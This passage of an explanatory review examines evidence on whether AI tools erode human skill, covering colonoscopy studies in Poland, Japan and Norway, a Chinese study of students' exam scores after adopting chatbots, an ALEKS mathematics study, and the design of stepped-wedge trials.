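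The measured factors therefore explain only about a sixth of the fall. Unmeasured factors could explain much more, and reanalysing the same records can't rule them out, but a comparison group might. The suspension was national, so other Polish centres lost their screening patients without gaining AI and could serve as the unexposed group in a difference-in-differences study. Randomising the order in which centres adopt AI would be better still, because centres that choose to adopt it may differ from those that don't.

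### The procedures with AI switched on

In the second period, the doctors also did 734 procedures with AI and found adenomas in 186 of them, or 25.3%. That rate was about three percentage points above their unaided rate in the same months and about three below their unaided rate before AI arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma with AI were 0.80 times the earlier unaided odds (95% interval 0.63 to 1.02).

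In the second period, the detection rate was 25.3 − 22.4, or about three points, lower without AI than with it. If nothing except AI had changed, the effect of prior use would be −6 points. Adding the three-point gain from having AI available gives −3, so the centres were, if anything, finding fewer adenomas with AI than they had found without it in the first period.

This is strange, because AI usually raises detection in trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled gain of 8.1 percentage points across 20 trials, and a relative gain of about 20% in a trial of the same Olympus system. That relative gain would have raised the original 28.4% to about 34%, far above the actual 25.3%.

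Healthier patients, hurried examinations or something else may have lowered detection in all procedures, with or without AI. If the unaided rate fell to 22.4% for that reason, a 20% relative gain from AI would raise it to 26.9%, close to the observed rate with AI. This explanation is an inference from the published rates, and Budzyń and colleagues did not test it. Skill loss could produce the same pattern, because a doctor who relies on AI may inspect the bowel less thoroughly even when the AI is on, and the system can mark only the polyps that the camera passes over. But the rates are evidence against the simplest version of deskilling, in which AI works as well as it did in the trials and doctors get worse only when working without it.

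These rates lead Budzyń and colleagues to suggest that trials of AI colonoscopy may overstate its benefit. In a typical trial, the doctors who treat the control group without AI have been using it on other patients. If that makes their unaided work worse, the control group's detection rate is too low. At the Polish centres, a trial run only in the second period would have shown a three-point gain from AI, while comparing the AI-assisted colonoscopies with those from the autumn, before AI was introduced, would have shown a three-point loss. Such trials measure how much worse doctors who are used to AI do without it, and readers take this for the full benefit of adopting AI.

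The argument is sound in principle, but its importance depends on how many trials had control groups whose doctors had been exposed to AI. Zhou objects that this would have to be checked trial by trial. Changes in detection rates during a trial would be a more direct check. If exposure weakens control groups, their rates should start out normal and then fall as the doctors get used to AI.

Results from ordinary practice are mixed. A three-month trial of another system at Stanford, Zhou's own hospital, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without it. But the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes a large study that randomised clusters instead of individual patients and still found a benefit. If the doctors in its control clusters never used AI, weakened controls cannot explain that benefit.

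### Regression to the mean, and plain chance

Rates fell the most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had not expected this. In their article, they suggest that centres with low rates may have had less room to get worse, or that the large falls may be regression to the mean.

Regression to the mean happens because any measured rate is part skill and part luck. A centre with the highest rate in one period has probably had some good luck with its patients. That luck is unlikely to repeat, so the centre's rate tends to fall in the next period even if nothing else has changed. The lowest rates tend to rise for the same reason.

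With about 200 procedures per centre, chance typically shifts a centre's detection rate by about three percentage points. Centre 3 started 11 points above the average, which is too far for chance to be the main reason. A rough calculation from the spread among the four centres suggests that regression to the mean would lower its rate by less than two points, but it fell by 12. Regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at the two lowest centres slightly, but they fell too. It may have exaggerated the differences between centres, but it doesn't explain why all four declined.

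A more worrying subgroup result is that the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Nobody had predicted this difference, and surprising subgroup results often fail to replicate. But if several of the women worked at Centre 3, a change in that clinic's patients or schedule could explain much of the overall result.

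The study's small samples are a problem throughout. The doctors averaged 42 unaided procedures each before AI was introduced and 34 after. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that in such a small dataset his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance, but he still called the result "certainly a signal".

The published 95% interval of −10.5 to −1.6 points is probably too narrow, because it treats the 1,443 procedures as independent. Patients at the same centre share doctors, schedules and waiting lists, so a change at one centre affects hundreds of procedures. If each centre counts as a single observation, the average change is −6.3 points, with a 95% interval of −14.2 to +1.6. A test with only four observations is very cautious, but the evidence is clearly weaker than the article's P value of 0.0089 suggests.

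### Lost skill or wandering attention

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Osmani doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suspects a change of habit. Romańczyk made a similar guess in an interview with Michigan Public (2025), saying, "We are subconsciously waiting for the green box to come out." The Polish researchers cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which found that doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was marking polyps.

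A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor was less attentive or less able to recognise it, but attention should be easier to restore than a lost ability to recognise flat or subtle polyps. The Polish data can't separate these explanations because the researchers recorded neither eye movements nor inspection time, and the doctors never stopped using AI.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They think doctors using AI may spend less effort watching for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. Their account is plausible, but if doctors had been exposing more of the lining, detection with AI would probably have gone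 up.

In their reply to this and two other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive test, and call for properly designed trials. Sánchez classes the result the same way, but many people who quote the six-point fall are less careful.

### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms and split patients equally between rooms with and without it, so doctors alternated between aided and unaided work, much as in Poland. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

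The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when a doctor finds an adenoma during a procedure and falls when the doctor doesn't. In the usual version, the rises and falls cancel out if the doctor finds adenomas at exactly the target rate. With a target of 25%, each success adds 0.75 and each failure subtracts 0.25, so 100 procedures with 30 successes raise the total by five. If a doctor is losing skill, the plotted line will eventually bend downwards.

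No such bend appeared in the unaided procedures. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived improved, and those with lower rates stayed about the same. Because of regression to the mean, the high group's rate should have fallen a little and the low group's should have risen. That makes the high group's improvement more impressive and the low group's steady rate slightly less reassuring.

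The study's length is a strength because a decline that takes years to develop would not show up in three months. It is also a weakness because, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Without a group that never used AI, a steady or rising rate could mean that doctors learned less than they would have without AI, or even that AI harmed their skill and ordinary experience masked the harm.

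Matching doesn't solve this. It made patients examined with AI resemble those examined without it, but measuring a change in skill requires comparing earlier and later patients examined without AI, and those two groups may have differed. The researchers also excluded 70% of the 18,962 people who had a colonoscopy at the centre, including everyone examined by a novice.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the journal that published the study, welcomes the result but notes that the study's authors included developers of the AI system. It also tries to reconcile the result with the Polish study by saying that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. That is a mistake, since every doctor in the Polish study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

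A letter by Henry and East (2026), *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different concern. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps at the expense of dangerous ones. In the Japanese data, high-grade adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, made up 4.6% in the group without AI and 3.0% in the group with it. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% and 0.7%, respectively.

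The counts in *Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura's group, make the difference look smaller. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. Out of 2,356 patients, those counts would be 3.4% and 3.1%, so the percentages in the letter seem to be shares of all the growths found, not of patients. AI helps doctors find many extra small polyps, so the serious ones make up a smaller share even when doctors find just as many of them. Doctors also found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, a difference that is harder to dismiss because chance alone would rarely produce it (P is roughly 0.04).

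According to the reply, AI is unlikely to have caused the gap. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and growths that large are hard to miss with or without AI. More likely, the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching didn't capture. If so, the patients examined without AI were less healthy, which would have made unaided detection look better than it was. This difference could have hidden a decline in skill only if it grew over the three years, and nobody has reported whether it did.

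### What happened when Norwegian centres removed the AI

In the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal (odds ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). A modest decline is still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate (odds ratio 0.69) is unlikely. However, the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so if the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, it would not have shown a similar decline in Norway.

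The seven less experienced doctors' detection rate seemed to improve, from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after it, but this was entirely because each doctor's share of the procedures changed. In the last phase, three of them did only 14 to 25 procedures each, while one with a high detection rate did 132, up from 71. If each doctor had done the same number as in the first phase, the final rate would have been 30.1%, nearly two points lower than before AI. Pedersen and colleagues allowed for this in their own model and found no change (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34).

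Time is also a problem in this study because every doctor went through the phases in the same order. For the less experienced group, the last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and ordinary practice in that time could have made up for some loss of skill. Evidence on beginners from other studies is no stronger. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors.

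Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the AI to mark a polyp might persist while doctors keep using it and fade once they stop. This doesn't explain the Japanese result, because those doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection didn't decline. A centre that already uses AI could test the idea by switching it off for three months, recording detection rates and withdrawal times weekly, and comparing them with those at a centre that keeps it on. If the habit explanation is right, unaided detection should recover at the first centre and stay low at the second.

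## Chinese secondary schools: when people choose for themselves to use AI

The four Polish centres introduced AI within a few weeks of each other, so there was no unexposed group to compare them with. When people decide whether and when to start using AI, those who haven't started can serve as the comparison group. Researchers call this staggered adoption. The comparison can mislead because people who start may differ from people who don't, or may start just as something else in their lives is changing.

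Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied the staggered adoption of generative AI among 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary-school students in a county in central China. The local education bureau supplied their monthly closed-book exam scores for 30 school months, starting in September 2022, along with their weekly homework scores and the time between opening and submitting each assignment. In late June 2025, the bureau asked the students in a survey when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

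The study measures unaided performance with closed-book exams, and few other studies of AI have monthly results for up to three years. The students chose their own tools and used them however they liked, so the results should reflect everyday use better than those of an experiment with a purpose-built tutor.

### One cohort at a time

The researchers used a method by the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, which splits staggered adoption into many small difference-in-differences comparisons. It has four steps:

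1. Sort students into cohorts by the month in which they first used AI.
2. For each cohort and each later month, calculate how much the cohort's average score has changed since the last month before adoption. Subtract the change among never-adopters over the same period.
3. Group the results by exposure time. The effect after two months is the average of every cohort's result two months after adoption, with larger cohorts counting for more.
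4. Average over a range of exposure times to get a single figure. For the monthly exams, the researchers used months 6 to 10.

Here is the second step for a cohort that adopted AI in October, with invented scores:

| | September | October | December | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in October | 101 | 99 | 90 | 82 |
| Never adopted | 100 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Adopters' change since September | | −2 | −11 | −19 |
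| Never-adopters' change since September | | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Estimated effect | | −2 | −12 | −20 |

The October cohort's effect after two months is −12. If that cohort has 100 students, and a January cohort of 300 students has an effect of −8 after two months, the weighted average is (100 × −12 + 300 × −8) ÷ 400 = −9.

A simpler regression, which gives every student and every month a separate baseline, can give a wrong estimate because it also uses early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. Between December and March, the January cohort lost eight points, but so did the October cohort, whose scores were still falling. Comparing the two would suggest that AI had no effect. In the Chinese data, the simpler regression gave an average loss of 10.4% across all months after adoption, while the Callaway and Sant'Anna method gave 13.5%.

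The method still depends on parallel trends between each cohort and the never-adopters.

### Better homework, worse exams

| Outcome | Effect of adopting AI | Months since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | 6–10 |
| Time per assignment | −19 minutes (from 64 to about 45) | 6–10 |
| Monthly exams | −20% | 6–10 |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | 24 or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 24 or more |

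The percentages are relative to the average score of students who weren't using AI, so a 20% loss takes an average student's score from 100 to 80. The loss on monthly exams was small at first, grew for about six months and then levelled off. Homework times fell over the same period, which suggests that students were gradually learning to hand over more of the work to AI.

Students in the top third before AI lost more (24%) than those in the bottom third (16%), and junior students lost more (24%) than senior ones (17%). The monthly exams mostly covered recently taught material, so lower scores mean that students learned less of it (forgone learning). The exams provide little evidence about whether students also forgot things they already knew.

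The full loss took longer to appear in scores on the entrance exams, which cover several years of work. Across all adopters, the average loss was only 7% on each exam. Strömberg and colleagues explain that recent adopters had learned much of the material before they started using AI. This is plausible, but each student took the 2025 entrance exam only once, so the researchers could not track how any student's loss grew over two years. They compared students who had adopted AI at different times, and the early adopters may have differed in other ways.

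The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. It shrank similarly among students who had started using AI in October 2022, so a change in who was adopting AI can't easily explain the trend. The researchers suspect that students or teachers were adapting.

### What 1.4 standard deviations means

Strömberg and colleagues also express the 20% loss as 1.4 standard deviations. Gabriel Demombynes's World Bank blog post *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls this "extraordinarily large" and contrasts it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI tutoring in Nigeria. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Chinese one is based on the standard deviation of students' average scores across seven to nine subjects.

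Averages vary less than single scores, since a student's good and bad subjects partly cancel out. If k subjects have the same standard deviation and the average correlation between them is r, then

SD of the average = SD of one subject × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k)

Dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes the same loss look bigger. In mathematics alone, scores fell by 22% and the standard deviation was 26%, so the loss was 0.84 standard deviations. That is still very large, and it is the fairer figure to compare with other studies, because most of them test one subject.

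The researchers say that averaging cut the standard deviation roughly in half. With eight school subjects, this requires a correlation of only about 0.14 between subjects. That is surprisingly low, because students who do well in mathematics usually also do well in physics. With a correlation of 0.6, the same 20% loss would be about 0.85 standard deviations instead of 1.4. The paper doesn't discuss why the subjects are so weakly related.

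### Were the adopters already in trouble?

Adopters' scores did not start slipping before they adopted AI, as they should have if students commonly turned to it because they had begun to fall behind. Over the ten months before adoption, the average scores of adopters and never-adopters moved together and differed by only about 0.2%. One bad exam in the month before adoption would, if anything, make the measured loss smaller, because the method measures each cohort's change from that month.

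A flat trend beforehand can't rule out a problem that begins in the same month as AI use. Demombynes gives the example of parents leaving the county for work, after which their children's marks might fall and the children might also start using AI because nobody is at home to help. Strömberg and colleagues reply that students without AI almost never lose 20% in six months (only five did). That count includes 2022 and 2023, when most students hadn't adopted AI, so any large shocks should have been visible among them.

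The reply is convincing about most of the loss, but smaller shocks could still have contributed. If one adopter in five had started using AI because of a problem that itself lowered their score by ten points, these problems would account for two of the 20 points. The reply also raises a question about the data, because one would expect illness, bereavement and absent parents to cause more than five such declines among thousands of teenagers. The published counts are also consistent with no student ever missing a monthly exam in Chinese, mathematics or English, although 125 of the 8,466 students in grades 9 and 12 have no entrance-exam score. Make-up exams might explain this, but the paper doesn't mention any.

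The never-adopters are another possible weak point. They made up only about 19% of students by June 2025, and students who avoid something most of their classmates use may be unusual. Their scores in September 2022 were nearly the same as the adopters' (98.5 and 99.3), and their recorded family backgrounds were similar. But the income records look unreliable, because about half of the families are listed as below 500 yuan a month (roughly US$70) in a county where annual output per person is nearly US$6,000.

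The researchers also ran the comparison with students who hadn't yet adopted AI added to the comparison group. The results and standard errors for exams, homework scores and homework time match the main ones to two decimal places. Adding thousands of students would normally change the figures at least slightly, so the software may have run the same comparison twice, in which case the check adds no support for the main results.

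The tests for effects on classmates are more useful. Students who never adopted AI did about as well in classes with many AI users as in classes with few. Teachers could have hidden part of the loss by writing easier exams as their students struggled, but the loss was 23% on county-wide exams, which were the same for every school.

The bureau had past scores only from each student's current school, so students in grades 7 and 10 have one year of data. Those who adopted AI before that year have no earlier score for the method to use. This may make the loss look too small. The high-school entrance exam sends some students to vocational schools, so those whom AI had harmed most by grade 9 may be missing from the senior grades.

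### When the outcome sets the date

Students reported the adoption dates from memory, sometimes more than two years later. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered with each AI tool, but nobody knows how many did. In *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, Henkel (2026) lists this reliance on self-reports among the study's limitations, along with the indirect measure of homework time and the lack of information about exam quality.

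Strömberg and colleagues consider whether students reported dates that were too late or too early. If the dates were too late, scores should have begun to fall before then, which didn't happen. If the dates were too early, perhaps because students registered long before they used AI much, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it really did, but the full loss would be about the same.

Some of the earliest reported start dates are hard to explain. One cohort reported first using generative AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before Doubao appeared. By March 2023, five months later, this cohort's exam scores were down by about 25%, one of the largest losses in the study. ChatGPT was not available in mainland China without a VPN, so it is unclear what these students were using. They may have counted older homework apps as generative AI. They may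 also have misremembered when they started, but then many of them would have had little or no exposure by March 2023, and the loss should have been small.

For the entrance exams, students with at least two years of exposure by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, which is also before Doubao was released. The 24% and 18% losses therefore depend on a small group of students whose start dates are among the most doubtful. The 20% loss on monthly exams is more reliable, because most students adopted AI in the last year of the study, when capable chatbots were easy to get.

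Faulty memory could also bias the results, a problem the researchers don't discuss. A student whose marks have collapsed may blame AI and report having started to use it when the decline began. Scores would then be flat before the reported date and fall after it, whatever caused the decline.

A study of scientists shows how badly results can be distorted when the outcome influences the recorded adoption date. Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that scientists posted more papers after adopting AI. They dated adoption to the first month in which a detection program flagged one of the scientist's abstracts as AI-assisted. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this rule produces an apparent increase in papers even if AI has no effect.

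Suppose the program flags each paper with probability p. In a month with n papers, the probability of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 20%, the chance of at least one flagged paper is 20% in a month with one paper and 49% in a month with three. Scientists therefore tend to be counted as adopting AI in busy months. The month before adoption tends to be quiet, because by definition it contains no flagged paper. Later months can contain any number of flagged papers, so output returns to its usual level, which looks like an increase.

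For a scientist who averages one paper a month, with ordinary random variation, their formulas give 0.8 papers in the month before the first flag, 1.9 in the month of the flag and 1.0 in each month after it. Output seems to have risen by 25%, from 0.8 to 1.0, though the scientist's productivity did not change.

Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the original analysis from real publication records and found an increase of about 43% after adoption. Flagging papers at random still gave an increase of about 35%, and flagging any abstract that contained the words "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%. They found an increase of about 12% even when they applied the detector to a period before ChatGPT existed. They conclude only that this method can't show whether AI changes scientists' output. The journal *PNAS* has since published the work, according to RITM, Renault's research centre.

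The Callaway and Sant'Anna method would not solve this problem, because the error is in the dates, not the averaging. The Chinese students' dates came from a survey, so the formula doesn't apply to them, but it would apply to many studies that use digital traces. For example, a study might date a programmer's adoption of AI to the first code change that names an AI model as co-author. Busy programmers are more likely to make such a change in any given month, so their output would seem to rise afterwards. Account records or licence dates are safer, because they don't depend on how much work a person did that month.

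### Sorting students by homework time

Strömberg and colleagues attribute most of the loss to students who let AI do their homework. Among students with more than five months of use, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes on average, faster than almost any non-user. These students had high homework scores and very low exam scores. The remaining users took between 50 and 65 minutes and did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same amount of time.

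It would be easy to conclude that AI is harmless to students who keep putting in the time. But homework time after adoption is itself something that AI changes, and comparing people who ended up with the same time can hide a loss. Here is an invented example:

| | Homework time | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent student without AI | 65 minutes | 105 |
| Same student with AI | 55 minutes | 95 |
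| Average student without AI | 55 minutes | 95 |

AI use has lowered the diligent student's score by ten points. But she scores the same as a non-user who spends 55 minutes on homework, so comparing users and non-users with equal homework times shows no harm. The same thing could have happened in the real data. Non-users who spent longer on homework did better in exams, and after six months of AI use, no student spent more than 65 minutes on it.

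The researchers respond that the slower AI users had about average exam scores before they adopted AI, so they weren't unusually strong students. This makes the problem less likely, but earlier exam scores don't show how long students used to spend on homework or how closely their parents watched them. The researchers also acknowledge that the relationship between homework time and exam scores may not be causal. A better comparison would sort students by how long they spent on homework before they adopted AI, which AI can't have affected.

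Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. But this comparison has the same weakness as others between heavy and light users.

Students saved between 2.2 and 2.8 hours a week, or 5–6% of their total study time, which seems too little to explain a 20% fall in exam scores on its own. The researchers suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other kinds of study, that students who skip it get less out of the next lesson, and that students who outsourced weekend homework probably outsourced other schoolwork too.

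The pattern across subjects is harder to explain by homework outsourcing. Students most often used AI for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30–40% used it for each of the other subjects. But the largest losses were in the social sciences, averaging 27%, compared with 17% in English. If 40% of all students used AI for geography, then about half of AI users did. For AI users as a whole to lose 27%, those who used it for geography would have had to lose about 54%, unless using AI in one subject also harms learning in others.

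The survey asked about AI use in each subject, so the researchers could test this directly. If AI use harms learning, a student who uses AI only for mathematics should do worse in mathematics than in history. Illness or a parent's absence would probably lower results in both, so a gap between the two subjects would be better evidence that AI was the cause.

Unrestricted AI use probably lowered these students' exam scores. The loss appears soon after adoption, follows months of parallel trends, and is in the same direction as the effect in the randomised trial in Turkish classrooms. Its size will remain much less certain until someone explains the oddities in the data or repeats the study elsewhere, preferably with usage logs instead of remembered dates.

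### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, didn't ask students about AI at all, which is an advantage because students don't always tell the truth. Their paper cites earlier work on 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. By contrast, almost none of the self-declared non-users in the Chinese study did their homework at the speed of AI users, so few of them seem to have been hiding AI use. This is surprising, given that teachers sent out the survey on behalf of the education bureau.

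The researchers analysed logs from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, where four of the five authors work. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were much harder to hand over because students had to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. The study uses a difference-in-differences design that compares kinds of problem rather than groups of people. The researchers didn't have to class anyone as a user or a non-user, so it doesn't matter who chose to adopt AI or when. The design does require parallel trends between the two kinds of problem.

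In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 31% in high school and 27% in college. It fell by 9% in middle school and hardly changed in Grade 5, where children presumably have less freedom to use AI. High-school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems before ChatGPT, so their figures are probably underestimates.

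The researchers checked whether students had simply become more efficient by looking at a mathematics placement test used by more than 400 American colleges. Some students take it under supervision and others take it at home. Relative time on word problems fell by 12% in the unsupervised tests and didn't change in the supervised ones. If students had become more efficient, they should have been faster in both.

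The researchers also used the test to check whether students had learned less. Most of its questions are chosen based on the student's earlier answers, but one in 30 is chosen at random, and the researchers used only those. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% interval 2% to 44%). Students who would otherwise have got 60% right would get about 53% right. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

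Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only explanation they can find for why scores fall on supervised tests and rise on unsupervised ones. That claim is too strong, because the two changes could have different causes. AI use during unsupervised tests would explain the rise, but something else could have made word problems harder and caused the fall, such as weaker reading among students whose schools had closed during the pandemic. The random questions go back only to the third quarter of 2020, which leaves little time before ChatGPT to check for such a trend.

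The evidence that students learned less is also statistically weaker than the evidence that they worked faster. It comes from 6,698 answers, compared with millions of time records, and has a p-value of 0.037. If the researchers assume a single drop after ChatGPT's release instead of a gradual decline, the result narrowly misses significance. The practice logs and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong.

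The ALEKS result is an average over all students, including those who never used AI, whereas the 20% loss in China applies only to adopters. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that by June 2025 AI had lowered the average exam score of all students in the county by 9.9%. The fall from 60% to 53% correct in the American ALEKS study is a similar relative loss, about 12%, though its interval ranges from almost no loss to more than 20%.

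The comparison between problem types will become less useful as AI improves. Newer models can read graphs and operate a browser, so students can increasingly hand over graph problems as well as word problems. The gap between the two would then shrink, and researchers could mistake this for a recovery when students were doing even less of the work themselves.

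## Randomising the order of rollout: the stepped-wedge trial

The Chinese students chose when to start using AI, and the researchers had to rely on the students' memories for the dates. An employer that controls access to a tool can avoid both problems by assigning start dates at random. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups get the tool one after another in random order until all of them have it.

Gan and Gan propose such a trial to find out whether people who check work with an automated tool lose the ability to check it without one. It would follow teams that do a recurring task, such as reviewing changes to software, where independent experts can establish the right answers. If real errors are too rare, the researchers would plant known ones in otherwise sound work. After a baseline test, teams would receive the tool in random order and keep it for their everyday work. At intervals, the researchers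 would switch it off and test everyone on new cases. They would also record how much each team relies on the tool and how much practice and training its members still get.

Everyone takes the test without the tool, so the difference in scores between teams that have used the tool and teams still waiting for it is the effect of prior use. The waiting teams do all their checking by hand, which is the comparison condition.

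### Four groups and five periods

The layout below has four groups, with one starting in each of periods 2 to 5. Each number is how many periods of exposure a group has had when it takes its test, and 0 means the group is still waiting.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
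| Group 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The standard model for such data comes from Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + θXᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

- Yᵢⱼ is the average unaided score of group i in period j.
- μ is the overall level of the scores.
- αᵢ is the lasting difference between group i and the others. Hussey and Hughes treat these differences as random draws from a normal distribution.
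- βⱼ is whatever raises or lowers every group's score in period j.
- Xᵢⱼ is 1 if the group has the tool in that period and 0 if it is waiting.
- θ is the effect of the tool on unaided scores.
- eᵢⱼ is the remaining error, which comes from testing a limited number of people on a limited number of cases.

The period effects, βⱼ, account for secular trends, which are changes over time unrelated to the tool. Suppose the tool has no effect on skill, but everyone's score rises by one point per period because people get used to the test. Group 1's average gain over baseline in periods 2 to 5 is then (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5 points. Comparing each group's average scores before and after it got the tool gives the same spurious gain of 2.5 points in all four groups. The error is visible in the groups still waiting for the tool. By period 3, groups 3 and 4 have gained two points without it, as much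 as groups 1 and 2 have gained with it.

If the Polish colonoscopy centres had started using AI months apart, the national suspension of screening would have affected centres with and without AI at the same time.

The order should be random even when the analysis includes period effects. If managers chose it, the keenest or best-run teams might go first, and their skills might have been changing differently anyway. Chance can also produce an unlucky order, especially when there are few groups. With four groups, one that is already declining for unrelated reasons has a one in four chance of going first. Each group in the table should therefore consist of several teams.

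The test cases must still be comparable across teams within each period. If all teams take the same test in each period and the one in period 4 is three points harder, β₄ absorbs the difference. But if the researchers test each team on cases from its own recent work, a team with the tool may score lower with no loss of skill, because the tool has dealt with the routine cases and left only odd ones for people to judge. This case-mix shift begins on the day the tool arrives, and neither the random order nor the period effects can remove it. Drawing the test cases from a common pool can remove it, and assigning several matched sets at random also limits the damage if one team tells another the answers.

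### What completed trials have measured

Hospitals have already rolled out AI tools this way, but none of the completed trials described here tested what staff could do without the tool.

The University of Wisconsin's health system gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in three randomly chosen waves. The scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The trial lasted 24 weeks, according to the seminar series Rethinking Clinical Trials. Afshar and Baumann (2026) report its effects on burnout, professional fulfilment and paperwork in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. After they excluded a few extreme values, time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* describes a stepped-wedge trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area, where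 AI software looked for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerted staff. The trial measured how quickly patients got treatment.

A larger trial in Brazil will randomise cities. According to its July 2026 protocol, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the trial will compare physicians' ordinary and AI-assisted reading of chest X-rays. This measures their performance with AI, so it won't show whether their unaided reading has changed.

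These researchers chose the design for practical reasons. Wisconsin couldn't introduce the scribe to everyone at once, as *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains. In Houston, the researchers worried that patients could suffer if staff were unsure whether an alert would come. An employer with similar constraints may accept a random rollout order more readily than a control group that never gets the tool.

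An unaided test would be a modest addition to a trial that is already happening. The Wisconsin researchers collected some relevant data. Professional coders scored 6,110 notes for how well they supported the billing diagnosis, and clinicians had written half of these without the scribe. The researchers could check whether those unaided notes got worse the longer a clinician had used the scribe. But clinicians decided when to use it, so the notes they wrote themselves may come from unusual consultations.

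Other kinds of trial have left the same gap. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials, at least 36 of them ordinary parallel-group trials. The longest follow-up was 12 months, and the review grouped outcomes as clinical, such as diagnostic accuracy, or organisational, such as workflow. Sánchez searched for direct evidence on clinicians' skill after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study, although Pedersen and colleagues had published their Norwegian trial by then. Outside medicine, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, but leaves long-run learning and deskilling to future research.

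### When skill erodes gradually

Hussey and Hughes's model has a single effect, θ, that appears in full in the first period of use and never changes. This assumption is reasonable for a surgical checklist, but skill should fade gradually without practice.

Suppose everyone starts with a score of 70 and each period of use lowers it by one point. Nothing else changes, so each group's score is 70 minus its number in the table. The average loss is two points across the ten cells where a group has the tool. But a least-squares fit with group effects, period effects and one constant effect of the tool gives θ = −0.5.

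As with the simpler regression in the Chinese study, the problem is that groups that already have the tool are used as a comparison for later ones. When group 4 starts in period 5, its score falls by a point, but so do the scores of the other three groups, which makes the tool look harmless. Comparisons with groups that are still waiting show a loss, and the estimate of −0.5 combines the two kinds of comparison.

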